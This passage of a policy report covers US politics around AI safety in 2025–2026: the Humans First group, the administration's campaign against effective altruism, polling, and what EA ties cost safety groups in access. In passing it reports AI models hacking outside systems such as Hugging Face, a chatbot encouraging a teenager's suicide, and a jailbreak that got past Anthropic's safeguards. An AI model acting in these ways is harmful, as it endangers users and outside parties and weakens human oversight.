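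By August, Humans First still seemed to have no influence on the president. An anonymous source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all" (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). The source may have wanted to belittle a critic, but in the reply Axios quoted, the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, did not claim any meetings and said he was confident that Trump would come to understand what his base wanted. Kremer had more success elsewhere. She was meeting lawmakers in July, and in September a Fox News Radio program devoted an episode to her group's case for guardrails (Toldi, 2026, *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I*). Fox News had been much harsher about RAND's Jason Matheny a year earlier.

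### The astroturf charge

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel argues that effective altruists have a "structural problem" with conservatives because their donors are Bay Area progressives, so they needed an organization that did not look like theirs. He points out that Zhang and Agarwal did not advertise their jobs at the Center for AI Safety when they set up Humans First. He also writes that the group's early Instagram account showed almost only staff of EA-aligned organizations.

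These facts support the charge for the group's first months, when its money and much of its leadership came from one nonprofit. Ornstein told NBC News about the loan in March, but only after the attack had begun. The Center for AI Safety denied having secretly planted conservatives in the group for effective altruism and wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better." The center had nonetheless received grants from Open Philanthropy. Allen said he had "not been head-hunted and stooged" and had been working on the subject for years.

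Schachtel's claim that the real aim is censorship has less support. The signers of the May letter mentioned disinformation but concentrated on physical and financial dangers. Schachtel also has an interest in the dispute. Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a Trump-aligned group that *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* says had shown no sign of spending its promised money almost three months after its debut.

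Kremer answered the funding charge by saying of Dustin Moskovitz, "We have not taken any money from him. I don't know who he is." She said Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First had separated from the center by the time she joined. Her denial of taking his money may be literally true, because the loan came from the center. Her claim about the separation is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, in which Steinhauser recommended her at the center's request, before the relaunch. As of August, Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not reveal its size. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other donors. Humans First could answer Schachtel better by repaying the loan and listing its donors than by citing Kremer's record of loyalty to Trump.

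Criticism from the right continued after the relaunch. In June, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, noticed that the group used a progressive fundraising platform, and Marc Andreessen called this "concerning." Humans First was then preparing protests against data centers in at least 13 places on July 18, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The conservative Daily Wire accused the group of organizing the protests through a leftist network (Berrien, *Fake MAGA?*). Others objected to Kremer herself, including Nathan Leamer, who helps run Leading the Future's advocacy arm and compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

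Transformer's reporter went to one of the protests, in New Jersey, where more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and none of those interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name. The local organizer learned that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally, though some progressives had already written to the organizer with concerns about the group's conservative ties. The residents' anger was plainly genuine, but they had been fighting data centers before Kremer's group arrived, so their protest is weak evidence of how many followers she has.

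### Clergy, parents and former members of Congress

Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck are harder to dismiss as fronts, and Schachtel makes little attempt to. He writes that their doubts about AI may be genuine and that the AI safety coalition "harvested" their views rather than creating them. Both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped bring about. Other supporters included the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several parents' groups and Pause AI. Critics can point to Vitalik Buterin's gift to the institute as an EA tie, even if most of the coalition's members have no such tie.

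Pastors can reach people who don't read policy papers. In May 2025, a group of ministers wrote to the White House asking for AI to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down. The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) reports that a year later more than 30 pastors signed the Humans First letter. Allen has taken his own warnings to churches, and Bannon told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that Allen was "perfect for that audience" because of his background in theology and his Southern manner. Steinhauser traces evangelicals' unease to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them, a belief that doesn't depend on any estimate of the odds of extinction.

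Pope Leo XIV has the largest audience of all and warned of AI's risks in his first encyclical, in May 2026. In an NBC News poll cited by The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, his net favorability was +34, while AI's was -20. But his popularity may not explain his message's appeal. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, Toscano and Stone showed voters unattributed quotations. Sixty percent agreed with the pope that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment," and 44% agreed with Hawley that AI works against "the working man." Only 35% agreed with Sacks about cutting red tape, and 32% with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The pope's statement was also the easiest to agree with, since it included no call for legislation.

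Parents whose children were harmed by chatbots have an authority that donors cannot buy. Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress in September 2025 about their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. The Alliance for a Better Future, which parents, technologists and conservative policy leaders launched in March 2026, used video of such testimony in its first campaign (*Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, 2026). Funding for these groups varies and is not always public, but a bereaved parent's testimony is no less true if an EA donor paid for the video.

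Former members of Congress have a different advantage, because they know their old colleagues and how to ask them for a vote. Brad Carson of Public First also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that opposed the ban on state laws. His Republican partner, Chris Stewart, became chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute in October 2025 (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). That position gives Stewart conservative credentials that no one from the Center for AI Safety could match. But his work with Carson is also tied to EA, through Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. By the end of June, that gift was only a quarter of the money the group said it had raised, according to Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

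AI safety groups have also been training messengers with no political background. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley where people who make videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips learned how to warn their followers about rogue AI. These creators have their audiences' trust, but they could lose some of it if viewers learn about the training from the groups' opponents.

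### What the new messengers want

Many of these messengers would campaign about AI even if nobody worried about extinction. Kremer told the New York Times, in a story reprinted by the Miami Herald, that the "monster of social media" had inspired her to get involved. The late conservative activist Charlie Kirk predicted in 2025 that job losses from AI would be a top issue in the 2028 campaign, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025).

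Some advocates welcome this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, argues that extinction is the field's least motivating message and that people act on concrete harms close to home. McCoy made a similar case while he was still at Humans First, saying that people talk about jobs and surveillance because they feel those problems now, but "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films (Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*). Engagious found that its participants supported six proposed safeguards, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch," whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. If that is right, advocates may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to get the rules they want.

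One reader of Transformer's article objected that it confused AI safety with AI governance in general, because unemployment is a serious problem but not a safety problem. Another feared that tying AI safety to a long list of left-wing causes would make it a partisan issue, and wanted advocates to address conservatives in their own language. Humans First is trying to do that, though a purely conservative group could also make the issue partisan.

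The coalition works best when it is blocking something. In 2025 a governor who wanted to protect children and an advocate who feared a catastrophe could both oppose the ban on state AI laws, because both needed states to be free to act. Writing a new law is harder, because Congress could satisfy many parents with rules for chatbots, and a town could stop a data center, without anyone checking whether the next model can help build a biological weapon. The May letter shows that populists will sometimes ask for those checks too, but Humans First spent the summer protesting data centers.

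The group's program has since become more conventionally conservative. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many effective altruists would support the export controls, but visa restrictions could keep out some of the foreign researchers on whom AI safety work depends. The Center for AI Safety would be unlikely to want that from a group it was secretly directing.

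## The administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name as an enemy of American AI. The attacks came within days of a call for slower development by the heads of several AI companies. Pete Hegseth had used the effective altruism label against one contractor in February. This time officials used it against the wider case for AI safety rules, three months after Trump himself had issued two fairly cautious directives on AI.

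### Mythos and the June directives

The administration was initially hostile to safety rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic eight months later. In May 2026, Platformer's columnist, who is engaged to an Anthropic employee, wrote that officials were reconsidering their position because of a new frontier model.

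Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed security officials because it was very good at finding flaws in code, which could help hackers break into sensitive systems. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic and the administration first tried to limit who could use it. But experts soon realized that other companies, including some in China, had similar tools or would before long, so restricting one model would not protect the government's computers.

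Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that told the National Security Agency to decide which AI systems are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a way for developers to submit them for independent review before release, so that developers can fix any flaws. Submission is voluntary, and the order does not let the government block a release. The Trump allies who signed the Humans First letter in May had wanted mandatory testing and government approval. The order also created a clearinghouse through which the government and companies can find and repair weaknesses that AI-assisted hackers might exploit.

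A national security memorandum issued on June 6 required defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test the systems rigorously. It banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of US citizens. This ban is weaker than the similar one among the two limits Anthropic had fought for, because Anthropic had objected that existing law allowed too much surveillance. The memorandum also let the government end contracts with suppliers that had "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Klare thinks officials wanted this power to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

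The directives addressed the risks of hacking, faulty software and uncooperative contractors. Neither required officials to believe that AI might wipe out humanity, so Trump could later call that fear a hoax without contradicting them. The administration's direction nonetheless encouraged some conservatives who wanted AI rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had told the New York Times in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction," mostly because AI was becoming more capable.

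Sacks, the official most hostile to AI safety groups, had left his post as AI czar by September but kept his influence. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, still described him as Trump's "influential AI adviser."

### The calls to slow down and Trump's reply

Alarm about AI had been growing since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Warnings spread on social media in the second week of September. Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and the rise of open-source AI.

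On September 12, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him, according to the Agence France-Presse report *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slower pace. The alarm sent stocks falling.

Trump replied on Monday, September 14, with six posts on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the fear of an AI takeover as "even wilder" than the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia or the "Global Warming Scam." He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He called opponents of AI and data centers "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel.'" That day he also called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's onstage interview at a conference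 in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

In one post Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." This doesn't fit well with the regulatory capture charge made by Vance and Sacks, who had said that companies wanted rules because they would profit from them. Both claims could be true only if the rules hurt the whole industry but hurt Anthropic's competitors more. Trump's own explanation was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and he accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

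### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Trump did not mention effective altruism in the posts that reporters quoted, but the Pentagon did. By Tuesday afternoon, an account named for the department's chief technology officer had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and added that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Emil Michael, who had led the failed talks with Anthropic, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." Forlini reports that he also called the ideology "dangerous."

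Sacks's accusation changed little from the year before. According to Scribner, he argued that organizations linked to effective altruism belonged to the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and wanted rules that could make the country less competitive. Basu adds that Sacks included former Biden officials in that group, which made the accusation more partisan.

The Pentagon's post came within three days of Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Trump was attacking the same warnings, though Gyauch-Lewis called it "seemingly unprompted." The post was also part of a larger campaign. On September 17, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was using memes to promote AI and cast effective altruists as the enemy.

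The theme of loyalty to the country continued on September 22, when Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in the technology, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026).

### The memo about Amodei

That week a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. A Trump political adviser who did not work there wrote it, and Curi and Caputo obtained a copy. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. The memo also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried and listed other things likely to offend conservatives, including abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds."

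The adviser placed Amodei at the movement's foundation and called his family's connections "The Anthropic knot." Amodei does have a family connection to the movement through his brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, but he was an early signer of Giving What We Can's pledge, not a founder of the movement. The memo did not directly link him to the views on abortion, animals or digital minds, so a reader could attribute them to him only by assuming that he agreed with other people in the movement.

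Some of the memo's examples also no longer reflected where the main EA money goes. Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop funding work on shrimp and digital minds, but two years later opponents were still using those causes against the movement and against a man who had not made the grants.

Curi and Caputo wrote that the memo's author had drafted it with Trump in mind. That may explain why the campaign targeted a movement most Americans had never heard of. Voters would need a long explanation before they could dislike effective altruism, but Trump wouldn't if he read in a short memo that his critics care more about shrimp than about American families.

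### The China argument

The administration said it opposed effective altruism because the movement's approach to AI safety would make the United States fall behind China. News agencies also carried this explanation abroad. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish agency EFE published in Paraguay by ABC Color, said the administration regarded effective altruism as a sectarian, catastrophist sham and a threat to American leadership.

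The argument is strongest against a slowdown by American companies alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused while Chinese developers kept working, China would have time to catch up. But Forlini reports that Trump also rejected an international slowdown, which would bind China as well. To object to that on the same grounds, he would have to think China would refuse to join or would cheat, and he had reason to worry about both. On September 13 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition." But Chen also warned that AI endangered China's own security. Xi Jinping was due at the White House the following week, so Trump had an unusually good chance to find out what China would accept.

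Another weakness is that the June order had already accepted some caution despite competition with China. Klare reports that the prospect of a Chinese equivalent to Mythos was one reason officials wanted American models tested and American systems repaired. The fear of falling behind China was therefore a reason for some safety measures as well as against others. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes the related criticism that once the administration treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can dismiss any slowing of American AI as dangerous.

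### Other explanations for the campaign

Reporters also suggested motives that officials did not give. Forlini pointed to the stock market, which depended heavily on AI companies and could fall if development slowed. She also thought opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to new laws. Effective altruism suited that purpose because most of its members lean left and some have argued for open borders.

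Basu thinks the reasons were more personal. Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement. It gave him data centers and factories to point to, a rising stock market, and famous executives competing for his attention. The warnings came from the kind of experts he likes to defy, and Basu argues that Trump took calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

These explanations are compatible, and what Trump wrote supports some of them. He called the warnings a conspiracy against the country and his legacy. The legislative motive is harder to confirm. Agence France-Presse described Congress as deadlocked on AI that week, so no law was imminent, but concern about AI safety was growing in both parties. An administration that wanted to prevent a bipartisan bill might reasonably try to make the subject look like a left-wing cause.

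Most of these motives would have existed without effective altruism. Trump would still have wanted to protect the stock market and his legacy, and to compete with China, if the movement had never funded AI safety. He denounced Amodei without mentioning effective altruism. His officials used the EA ties to give the opposition a name and attribute strange beliefs to it.

Dislike of Anthropic also played a part. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Trump's circle thought the company employed too many liberals, former Biden officials and "strange Californians." Months before the memo, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president. White House officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. That remark could as easily have been about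 his manner as about effective altruism.

### How the targets and their critics responded

Effective altruist organizations did little to defend themselves, as Olvera complained in October. Even the head of Coefficient Giving conceded that the label had negative associations. Silence had some advantages for groups that wanted to keep working with Republicans, since a public argument would have drawn attention to their donors. But it meant that officials who read the memo were unlikely to hear a rebuttal.

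AI companies responded mainly by talking about AI. Amodei promoted the technology's benefits on X, and Anthropic relied on its leaders' earlier statements that they did not belong to the movement. The company did not drop its warnings about AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried to win over the public with a more cheerful message, but on the day of Trump's posts Microsoft published a code of conduct stating that AI "should not exceed human control." By then, companies that wanted no connection with "doomers" were making some of the promises that safety groups had asked for.

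Republicans who favored rules had little reason to defend effective altruists and could promote their own proposals more easily without them. Humans First, for instance, called its October program "America First."

People outside the administration also continued to criticize the movement. One Democratic donor, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous" and that their statements about AI safety were "bullshit." The donor's investment is a reason for some skepticism. Gyauch-Lewis, who had no stake in the industry, attacked both the movement and the administration, joking that the administration was hostile to "both effectiveness and altruism." Neither critic wanted to help Trump, so the movement he was targeting had few supporters even among his opponents.

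### What the polls showed

In the best-known poll of the period, conducted by Politico, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini used it as evidence that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results on September 16, only two days after Trump's posts, so Politico must have done most or all of its interviews before many people could have heard of the campaign. The 63% is better treated as a measure of opinion when the campaign started.

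Later polls asked different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published around September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about AI's scientific benefits. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 73% can't be compared directly with the earlier 63%, because a person can be concerned about a risk they consider small. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

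The most awkward results for the White House came from an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, the administration's main argument against slowing down. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

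Three weeks of attacks on "doomers" had not persuaded most Americans to stop worrying about AI. Worry might have been higher without the attacks, but nobody can tell without a poll that asked the same question before and after them. News about AI was also bad throughout the period. On September 29, for instance, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Trump's 67% also partly reflects his general unpopularity, and few respondents thought either party had an advantage on AI.

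None of these questions measured opinion of effective altruism. Forlini wondered whether the administration would neutralize the movement or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had." Rethink Priorities could find out by repeating its 2025 survey.

### From September to December

The first major policy after the attacks was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding." It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but relies on the companies to police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The same day, Trump ordered the government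 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The White House still wanted Amodei's signature on the accord despite the attacks on him, and he signed less than a week after news of the memo broke. He told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The text mentions future "laws or regulations," which leaves room for stricter rules. The companies also promised to use outside evaluators, which could create work for groups with EA funding, because Coefficient Giving has paid for research on how to test AI systems.

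There is little sign that officials imposed penalties after their verbal attacks. The largest exclusion, the Pentagon's removal of Claude from classified work, resulted from the earlier contract dispute and was nearly complete before Trump's posts. The attacks also did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November, although Curi and Caputo had called them a worry for investors.

A federal investigation would be a greater threat to nonprofits. Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'* (2026) reported on September 3 that Democrats were looking into a Trump plan to have the Internal Revenue Service target left-leaning nonprofits. Effective altruist funders could plausibly be included, given Moskovitz's gifts to Democrats, but no public evidence connects them to the plan. There is also no documented case of an agency canceling a grant or sending away a fellow because of the September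 campaign. Such penalties could take months to become public, because tax inquiries are usually confidential and an office can decline to take another fellow without announcing it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. When they take over the committees in January, Senator Cruz and other Republican chairmen will lose control of subpoenas and have less power to investigate the movement. The administration will still control tax enforcement and federal contracts, and the June memorandum lets it drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies.

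## What the ties cost: accounts of access and the record of results

A group can lose influence in Washington when a staffer stops asking for its advice or a committee invites someone else to testify, even if no one cancels a grant or sends away a fellow. The group may never learn why. The advocates who have described their meetings with congressional staff mostly report a friendly reception, and the best-documented blocked appointment involved a link to Anthropic, not to effective altruism. But there are few accounts of these meetings, and most come from people who had a reason to think the meetings went well.

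### Defining the cost

The harm done by the reputation of a group's EA ties is the difference between its access and results and those of a hypothetical group with the same staff, budget and proposals, but with money from a donor nobody attacks. A comparison with the same group had it never received EA donors' money is less useful. Without that money, a group like the Horizon Institute might not exist, so the ties would often appear to be a net benefit.

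Since nobody can observe the imaginary group, a researcher would need a real one in its place. Suppose a group with EA ties had 50 meetings with Republican offices in the year before a hostile news story and 30 in the year after. If a similar group without ties went from 50 meetings to 40 over the same period, the story probably accounts for about 10 of the first group's 20 lost meetings. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison, and it works only if both groups would have lost the same number of meetings without the story. For a cleaner test, a group could email the same offer of a briefing to every congressional office, name its main donor in a random half of the emails, and compare the replies.

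Nobody seems to have published either kind of study, and congressional offices do not have to release their calendars. Counting meetings can also miss a loss of access, since even unwelcome groups usually get one or two, as Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy acknowledged. Repeat meetings, meetings with senior staff, and requests for comments on a draft bill are better signs of access.

The harm EA ties can do to a bill is limited by the chance it would have had of passing without them. If a licensing bill had a 2% chance of passing with ideal sponsors, its supporters' EA ties can have lowered that chance by at most two percentage points. Congress passes few bills of any kind, so the ties could have made many conversations harder while changing hardly any laws.

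### What else changed

Party control changed while the attacks on effective altruism were growing. A Republican office that lost interest in an AI safety group in 2025 may have been reacting to reports about the group's donors or following a new president who had promised to undo Biden's AI policy.

Industry spending was rising too. In 2025 TIME reported that AI companies and investors had pledged up to $200 million to new super PACs. Their lobbying had begun to work before those pledges. In 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the House's AI task force, told Politico that licensing advanced AI was "the wrong path." He thought his colleagues were also becoming more skeptical. The industry would have lobbied against licensing no matter who funded the people who supported it.

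The proposals also changed, which makes it hard to compare a group's reception from one year to the next. The Center for AI Policy rewrote its model bill for Republicans in April 2025. Dean Ball, the conservative analyst who later wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. By then, new "reasoning" models had impressed him. Both bills had supporters with EA ties, so the ties cannot explain why he changed his mind.

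The people who know most have reasons to keep quiet or slant their accounts. Employees of AI safety groups may depend on the donors whose reputation is in question, and several researchers who criticized those donors to Politico did so anonymously. The groups' opponents benefit when the groups look isolated. The source who told Axios that nobody at Humans First had access to the White House was also anonymous.

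### Meetings in 2023

The most detailed first-hand account is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between two pseudonymous writers, Orpheus and hath, on the rationalist forum LessWrong. Orpheus worked on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety and had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. The center had received money from both FTX and Open Philanthropy, and Orpheus named it in the emails asking for meetings. The meetings took place half a year after FTX collapsed but before Politico began its series on Open Philanthropy, so the account is a useful baseline.

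Most staffers had no firm opinion on the idea of extinction, though Orpheus had expected them to laugh at it. They were glad to meet someone who could explain what a language model was, and they asked how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's. Some staffers shared drafts or introduced Orpheus to colleagues, and Orpheus met two members of Congress this way.

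The obstacles in the account are ordinary ones, and effective altruism is not among them. Staffers were busy with other priorities, and many asked for draft legislation that Orpheus did not have. Even people who found the extinction risk believable usually had no plans to work on it. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who both cared a lot about the risk and could do much to advance a bill.

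Orpheus had reason to see the trip as a success, but acknowledged that staffers are supposed to be kind and would not tell a visitor that a meeting had wasted their time. The timing also helped, because ChatGPT was six months old and the center's statement on extinction came out during the trip. Orpheus said little about superintelligence or loss of control, listing them among other dangers. The meetings show that the center's name did not keep Orpheus out, but they were a weaker test of how staffers would react to the movement's more unusual beliefs.

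Some of the resistance came from other people in AI policy. Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 of them beforehand. Most were unsure about the plan, and one prominent person told Orpheus outright not to go. Orpheus thought this caution had slowed new policy work considerably. If so, AI safety groups lost some access to officials because they never asked for it.

### Republican offices before and after the 2024 election

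Green-Lowe's experience covers the period after Politico's series. He reported in 2025 that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter, and held 406 meetings in total. He said the offices' most common questions included what other groups thought of the center's policies, because they wanted to back bills that could pass. He did not list questions about the center's donors among them. The center endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who had pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security commitments, in language that partly echoed the center's candidate survey.

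Green-Lowe was asking for donations to keep the center open, so he had good reason to stress its access. He also had a motive to blame the center's troubles on the movement's reputation, but he didn't. In the same period he said that Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. He attributed Republican opposition mainly to a general dislike of regulation and a desire to reject everything Biden had done. In his view, advocates had made this worse by working through Biden's executive order instead of insisting on bills with sponsors from both parties.

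Conservatives who opposed AI safety rules gave similar reasons. A month before Trump returned to office, Ball and the journalist Timothy B. Lee interviewed Jon Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America with many Republican contacts. In the interview, published as Lee's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, Askonas said existential risk was "not very compelling" in Washington as a reason to act. He expected JD Vance to worry first about China, then censorship, then AI's economic effects. He thought a proposal to pause AI or limit the size of models would lose to national security arguments unless its supporters could connect it to China.

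Ball added that the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to include discrimination, which Republicans saw as "woke." He also thought safety advocates had overestimated their leverage after the release of ChatGPT, when some proposed licenses for AI developers and criminal penalties for publishing certain open models. In more than an hour, none of the three men mentioned effective altruism or its donors. Askonas objected to the policies themselves. He criticized the field's thinkers by name and found their plans to control AI development "terrifying," so he was not leaving out the donors to be polite.

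Askonas also predicted that an accident could quickly change the politics of AI, and the administration's response to Mythos in spring 2026 partly confirmed his prediction.

Interest in Congress was already growing by then. In *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Abby Babby (2025) described a hearing of the House committee on competition with China. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a fight scene from the *Matrix* films to illustrate an AI turning on humanity and announced an "AGI Safety Act." Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, warned of AI that could automate AI research, and of China getting it first. Babby concluded that policymakers already knew AI was important and now needed to hear what to do about it.

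At the hearing, members of both parties repeated the movement's ideas in public. That does not establish that they were willing to meet the movement's organizations, since an official can accept an argument and still avoid the people who first made it. The post was also written for readers who would welcome the news. Still, members would probably not have raised the subject in front of cameras if the label had made it too politically risky to discuss.

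### Refused meetings and blocked appointments

No congressional office is on record as saying that it turned down a meeting, withdrew an invitation to testify or ended a fellowship because of EA ties. In the closest executive branch case, Curi and Caputo reported that White House officials advised against a meeting between Trump and Dario Amodei.

The clearest case of a blocked appointment is Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. The department then replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026),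 in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* gives a reason, citing a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* says Burns lasted four days, while Mitchell's sources said he was still going through the hiring process. None of these accounts mentions effective altruism, and the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk only weeks before his removal.

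Paul Christiano had closer documented ties to effective altruism than Burns did. He got his job in 2024 despite the staff anger that VentureBeat reported, and he kept advising the renamed center under Trump. The cases don't match exactly, because an adviser attracts less attention than a director, but they suggest that by 2026 a past job at Anthropic hurt a candidate more than past ties to effective altruism.

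Other people may have withdrawn or never applied because they expected trouble. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. One reason the post gives is that they want political alliances too broad for "a niche ideology." This shows that insiders think the label is a political liability, though they could be wrong about how much officials care.

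### Access that Anthropic lost and regained

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration changed several times in little more than a year, while its EA ties stayed much the same. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports that in 2025 Amodei joined Trump at an energy event in Pittsburgh, and another executive attended a White House health care event where the president mentioned the company by name. Sam Altman, the article notes, had once compared Trump to Hitler and had also donated heavily to Democrats, but OpenAI still became a favored supplier.

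After Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in early 2026, the White House considered an executive order to remove the company from the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By late April, it was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and use Anthropic's Mythos model (Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026)). The National Security Agency was already using a preview of the model. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took his concerns seriously and helped reopen communication with the company.

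A new dispute began in June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Bessent to a "jailbreak," a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Amodei then received a letter that effectively required the company to take the models offline. He called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who confirmed that this was the goal. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the models returned on July 1 after CAISI and the National Security Agency demanded further fixes, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

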